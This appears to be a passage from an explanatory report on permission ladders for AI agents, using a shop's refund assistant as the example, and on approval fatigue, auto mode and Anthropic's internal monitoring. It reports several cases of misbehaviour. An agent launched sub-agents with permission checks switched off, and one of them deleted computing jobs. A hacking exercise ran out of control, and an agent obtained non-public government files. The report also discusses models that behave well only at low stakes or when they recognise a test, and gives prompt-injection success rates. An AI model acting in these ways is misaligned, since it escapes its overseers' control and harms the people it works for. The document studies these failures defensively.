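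| Request | Record | Input | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Hale logs in and asks for £38.50 back on her card | 3 | 3 | 3 | Level 3, so the assistant pays |
| The same complaint comes from an unverified email address | 3 | 1 | 3 | Level 1, so a clerk decides |
| A logged-in customer wants £15 sent to a new bank account | 3 | 3 | 1 | Level 1, so a clerk decides |
| A clerk's note asks for a £600 refund, which the shop holds for 48 hours | 4 | 4 | 4 | Level 4, so the assistant pays after the hold |

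Under this rule, the assistant can no longer pay Ruth Hale based on her original email. It can only draft the refund or ask her to log in. Some customers will find that annoying, so the shop might reasonably allow unverified senders refunds of up to £20.

The assistant might fall to Level 1 during the 48 hours, before the £600 refund is paid. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose limit shrinks while its order is waiting in a queue. The scheme numbers every change in the agent's authority and rejects any action approved under an old number. The shop's code should likewise apply the rule again when the refund is paid.

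### How other schemes set levels

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a developer may give a very capable model little independence. They also propose autonomy certificates to govern how agents behave. A certificate that stated only the user's role would be of limited use to the shop, though, because the user is an approver whether the limit is £20 or £1,000.

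The ladder most resembles the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework*, in which agents rise from Intern through Junior and Senior to Principal. According to a summary by Agentic Trust, one stage requires people to accept more than 95% of the agent's recommendations for at least four weeks, and another requires at least eight weeks without a critical incident. A critical incident sends the agent back to Intern. Weeks are a poor unit because agents handle different numbers of requests in the same time. An agent that handles ten requests a week has only 80 trials in eight weeks, and a clean record over 80 trials is compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%. At 10,000 requests a week, a clean record over the same period would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 27,000.

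IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronic systems, works in the opposite direction. It has four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that operates continuously, the lowest level allows between one and ten dangerous failures per million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Engineers work out the required level from the hazard, not from a record of good behaviour, and then have to show that the protection meets it. The level applies to the protection, such as the valve that releases pressure from a boiler, and not to the boiler itself. By that reasoning, the shop should set its strictest requirements for the code that caps refunds rather than for the model, which corresponds to the boiler.

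A regulator can also narrow a permission without withdrawing it. Suppose a state allows driverless cars, and several of them drive into a section of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, and the cars have a better overall safety record than human drivers.

The state could still reasonably bar the cars from freeways at once, because closed freeways are rare and an average over all the cars' miles reveals little about how they handle them. It could leave the cars on city streets, where nothing had gone wrong. If the shop's assistant started to mishandle oven complaints, the shop could likewise send those to a clerk and let the assistant keep handling kettle complaints.

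### Scores that people or models can game

Once a score controls access, people have a reason to improve the score itself. Clerks who want less work can approve everything, which will make the assistant's record look perfect. The deliberately wrong requests in the clerks' queue should reveal this, and Weber and Taneja recommend the same test.

The shop's developers could also adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes the 300 reviews. This is a good way to improve the assistant, but it turns those reviews into training material, so the shop needs 300 new ones before promoting the assistant.

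The assistant must not be able to alter its level or the log. The system in *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) stores each skill's trust level in a file that agents work from, but rejects any agent's attempt to change it. It also keeps refunds above a threshold under human control, whatever the agent's record. Attackers might try to lower the score, for example to overload the clerks. The ladder makes this harder by counting only successful attacks, not attempts.

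### Keeping a record across model versions

A reset after every model change causes long delays. If the shop receives 500 requests a month for between £100 and £1,000, reaching Level 4 takes six months, and a newer model may well arrive before then.

The schemes differ on whether a model change requires a reset. Agentic Trust reports that in the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, a change to the underlying model resets the evaluation completely. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, automatically demotes an agent if an upgrade worsens one of its measured rates past a threshold. Shajari's scheme falls in between, letting authority continue after a change only if the evidence still applies.

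For the shop, a full reset is safest, and the new model can regain permissions without much human work. Clerks have already decided thousands of old requests. The shop can run the new model on those emails, with the payment tool disconnected, and have code compare the actions it requests with what the clerks decided. A person only has to look at the disagreements. If the model matches the clerks on 3,000 varied requests, the shop could reasonably put it back at Level 3 within days. The shop should still hold back Level 4 until the model has a record on live requests, because old emails don't contain new attacks and a model may recognise a replay as a test.

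### Good conduct at low stakes

An assistant that handles £20 refunds well may do badly with £1,000 refunds. Large claims attract more skilled thieves, and a model with bad aims might behave well until the sums were worth stealing. The ladder deals with part of this problem by counting only reviews of requests in the range that the next level would add. While the assistant is at Level 3, clerks still decide every request above £100, so the shop can compare the assistant's drafts with their decisions before any large sum is at risk.

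The shop can't observe in advance how the assistant behaves when nobody reviews its requests first. Spot checks help only if the misconduct is repeated. If clerks check one refund in five, they have a 20% chance of catching a single theft and an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. For a harm that needs to happen only once, such as leaking the customer list, no record at lower levels is good enough, and the shop has to rely on the ceiling. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction: agents can have standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, but permissions in areas such as healthcare have to adapt to the risk.

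### Who does the measuring

The shop can count its own wrong refunds, and the 3,000 reviews for Level 4 add little to its costs because clerks would be deciding those requests anyway. But it depends on the laboratory for evidence about the model's training and aims, and the laboratory wants to sell the model.

Outside auditors could help if they have a clear standard to measure the laboratory against. But if a laboratory chooses its own auditor, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, yet investors still find their reports useful, partly because the auditors follow common standards and can be sued. An audit would be most useful to the shop if it named the model version it covered and reported how often that version exceeded its permissions when using tools. The shop could then use the result to decide how many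 of its own reviews to require before a promotion.

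## How developers and laboratories decide how far to trust models

The permission schemes described so far depend on somebody studying a record and then setting a limit. More often, a developer in the middle of a task sees a request to approve an agent's command, and either clicks "yes" or changes a setting so that the requests stop appearing. These clicks and settings determine what many agents can do, so it matters whether people base them on how reliable the agents are.

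### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability at the task justifies. A clerk who approves everything the refund assistant requests relies on it too much and will eventually send Ruth Hale's £38.50 to a stranger. Investigating every £15 refund from scratch would be relying on it too little, since the shop would then pay for both the assistant and the work it was meant to save.

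Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation and "disuse" to mean relying on it too little. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

Trust can be about right on average and still be wrong for each task. Suppose the assistant gets 999 in 1,000 kettle refunds right but only nine in ten refunds on leased ovens. A clerk who checks one request in twenty, whatever the product, is probably checking too many kettle refunds and certainly too few oven refunds.

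Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A busy person may rely on a system they distrust. Surveys mostly measure trust and usage records measure reliance, and for coding agents the two give rather different results.

### What developers say

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers, 33% said they trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% a year earlier. Yet the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, as The Decoder reported in *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

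Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (March 2026) reports on a smaller, more recent survey. Lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI, cited by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56% to 44%. The two surveys had very different samples, which could explain part of the change.

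Concern about accuracy and security doesn't seem to keep people from using agents. Software architects were more concerned than most, but 52% of them used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers.

Checking also takes time. The code-analysis company Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers in October 2025, and its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that faster code generation hasn't produced the large productivity gains many people expected and that verification has become a new bottleneck. A developer under pressure to deliver therefore has a reason to check less, even if the code hasn't improved.

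### What developers do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic studied how often they did so in February 2026, in work that The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). By their 750th session, the figure was above 40% (Resilient Cyber, *The human in the loop illusion*).

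jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be better calibrated, because someone who has watched hundreds of sessions has a good idea of which tasks go badly.

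Anthropic describes the trend as a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may be adjusting the product to their preferences. Selection may also contribute, since people who had bad experiences probably stopped using the agent long before their 750th session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is practically the same as allowing everything.

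These figures are consistent with the April survey, in which users of many products reported what they usually did. A developer who requires approval for every change counts among the survey's cautious 60%, even if they approve every one.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. People may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

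To test reviewers' attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the planted command. The rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates compare different people, but the drop is what approval fatigue would produce.

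The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a developer guarding a company's database would probably do better. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with "auto mode", in which another model decides whether each action may go ahead. The exact percentage may not apply elsewhere, but a rate this low makes it unsafe to assume that someone who approved an action has checked it.

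The earlier calculation of when a check is worth its cost assumed that the shop's clerks catch 80% of harmful oven refunds. If they caught 13.6%, each £2 review would save about 7p instead of 40p.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers rejected six of the commands it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the total only to 943.

Auto mode does less well at catching agents' real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

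Anthropic therefore says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This is consistent with the August result, because the human review there was mostly not careful. The shop's choice depends on whether its reviewer is careful, which it can't learn from the approval rate.

### Why the approval rate isn't enough

Suppose clerks review 10,000 refund requests, 100 of which are bad. If they catch 30 of the bad ones and reject nothing else, they approve 9,970 requests, or 99.7%. The approval rate would be 99% if they caught all 100 and 100% if they approved everything unread, a difference of one percentage point.

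Mistaken rejections make the rate even less informative:

| Reviewer | Bad requests caught, of 100 | Good requests rejected, of 9,900 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but strict | 95 | 205 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |
| Catches some, rejects nothing else | 30 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Never reads | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Attentive users of a reliable agent could also produce Anthropic's 97% figure. The planted commands are much better evidence that many people weren't reading.

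The shop can run the same test on its clerks. It adds 50 deliberately wrong requests to their queue, spread across the day, and has its code ensure that none can pay out. Suppose the clerks also reject 30 real requests, and a second person confirms that all 30 were bad. The share of planted requests they catch then gives an estimate of how many real ones they missed:

```
bad requests in total ≈ bad requests rejected ÷ share of planted requests caught

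15 of 50 caught:   30 ÷ 0.30 = 100   so about 70 got through
48 of 50 caught:   30 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 31    so about 1 got through
```

The log of real requests shows 30 rejections and a 99.7% approval rate in both cases. In the first, the clerks approve most bad requests along with the good ones. In the second, the approval rate is high because the assistant rarely makes a bad request, so the clerks' trust is well placed. Fifty planted bad requests are enough to tell the cases apart. If the clerks catch 15, their true catch rate is probably between about 19% and 44%, and if they catch 48, it is probably at least 86%.

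The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted mistakes resemble real ones. A £3,850 refund for a kettle is easier to notice than a £38.50 refund for the wrong customer's kettle, so the shop should plant both kinds. It should also count how many good requests the clerks reject, because a clerk who refused everything would catch every planted mistake. Clerks who know about the test may read more carefully, which is welcome, but the result may then overstate how well they would do if the shop stopped planting requests.

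If the clerks score badly, asking them to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. Sending them fewer requests would be better, and the permission ladder does this by using code to decide the small ones. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) likewise reports that human approval is a common safeguard but not always the recommended one. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, suggests matching controls to the stakes. An agent that summarises public documents needs fewer controls than one that can move money.

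### How Anthropic treats its own models at work

Laboratories also use their own models, and they have more evidence about them than anyone else. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which covers the company's August *Risk Report*. The *Risk Report* and a later statement describe several kinds of safeguards for this work.

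The first is isolation. Anthropic runs training and evaluation in sandboxes separate from its production systems, and uses its own models to look for weaknesses in them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Its most autonomous internal agents run in a sandbox or under the same kind of automatic check as auto mode.

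Anthropic uses software to review code changes to its infrastructure before they take effect. Mowshowitz reports that the reviewer is Claude Opus 4.8, and infers that people no longer do most internal code reviews. If so, one Claude model often reviews what another has written, and may miss the same errors.

The models that monitor agents' work after the fact read all the logs for some kinds of use, but only small samples for others. They look for deception, sabotage, weakened security, serious departures from what the user wanted, and attempts by an agent to make itself harder to observe. New models now go through a review before staff can use them widely. Anthropic first gave Model 2, its strongest internal model, to a limited group working under better controls.

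An incident in the August report shows how these safeguards can fail to apply. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent a loosely defined task on a highly sensitive computing cluster. As ai.rud.is recounts in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. People found out when one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. The agents had this much freedom because nobody had revisited the instructions, and it appears that no one had decided they deserved it.

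Anthropic's staff also have trouble with repetitive review. Automated monitors flagged faults in some of the exercises used to train its models, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in training for longer. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

Even good monitoring helps only if someone acts on it quickly. UK AISI contained its runaway hacking exercise within an hour of noticing unusual traffic. In another case that Goli describes, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible did not hear about it until 10 September.

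### Doubt or ordinary good practice

These safeguards could mean that Anthropic doesn't believe its own alignment claims, or that it is doing what any careful software company does. Each reading explains part of the evidence.

Companies isolated test systems, reviewed code and blocked unneeded network traffic long before language models existed. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this rule also applies to human employees. Auto mode fits the second reading too. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager help, because it had examples of both from its staff's sessions. In one example, an agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted shared copies of code.

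Some of Anthropic's monitors look for sabotage and for agents evading observation. Anthropic built these because a model might have bad aims, so ordinary good practice doesn't explain them. It also relies on them in its argument that catastrophic risk is low, so they aren't only for show. Anthropic does doubt its models, but it says so publicly. In its August statement, it wrote that "our models are not perfectly aligned" and attributed the summer's hacking incidents partly to motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models. The first reading requires the company's statements to differ from its actions, and on this point they hardly do.

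Changes in Anthropic's safeguards show more about how far it trusts its models than the existence of those safeguards does. In July it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, and in August it extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest agents. If good alignment scores determined its controls, one would expect it to have relaxed them. This isn't a clean test, because the models had also become more capable. The immediate cause of the extension was the hacking incidents, after which Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence in evaluations.

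In the same month, Anthropic did relax one control for its customers by making auto mode the default for many of them. Its main argument was that an automatic check outside the agent caught more dangerous commands than people did, not that Claude had become trustworthy enough to work without approval. As originally built, the checking model didn't read the agent's explanations, so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved.

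### Whether alignment claims change anyone's settings

There is little sign that alignment claims affect how much freedom ordinary users give their agents. If users responded to each new system card, autonomy should jump when a laboratory releases a better-aligned model. In Anthropic's February study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but the increase was smooth across model releases. This evidence is weak because it covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, and a claim might influence people gradually. Users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience, and this trend is easier to see than any effect of a release.

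Convenience has a clearer influence. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Anthropic's auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic advertises that teams using the mode complete about 25% more code changes. Cost also affects adoption. Anthropic stopped charging many customers for the mode's extra computation. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of people who saw cost as a barrier to using agents fell from 53% to 38%.

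Employers and industries probably also affect how much developers use agents. In April, 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking and other financial services, although both can buy the same models. Stack Overflow asked respondents about cost, company policy, security, accuracy, integration and quality of work, but not whether they thought a model was aligned, so its results can't rule out that this belief influenced their use.

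UK AISI's hacking exercise is the clearest case of expectations about alignment affecting how a test was set up. The testers left out explicit limits, partly because they weren't sure that models with alignment training needed them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the limits in every prompt.

Some evidence about how a model behaves should affect which checks its users leave on. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist planted instructions, using software versions from July 2026. With extra safeguards off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If those figures hold up in a test that Anthropic didn't pay for, a user with calibrated trust would be much more reluctant to switch off the checks for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the Claude models.

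Nobody has published data showing whether users do this. A laboratory could find out by showing a random half of its new users a short summary of such results, then comparing the two groups' permission settings after fifty sessions.
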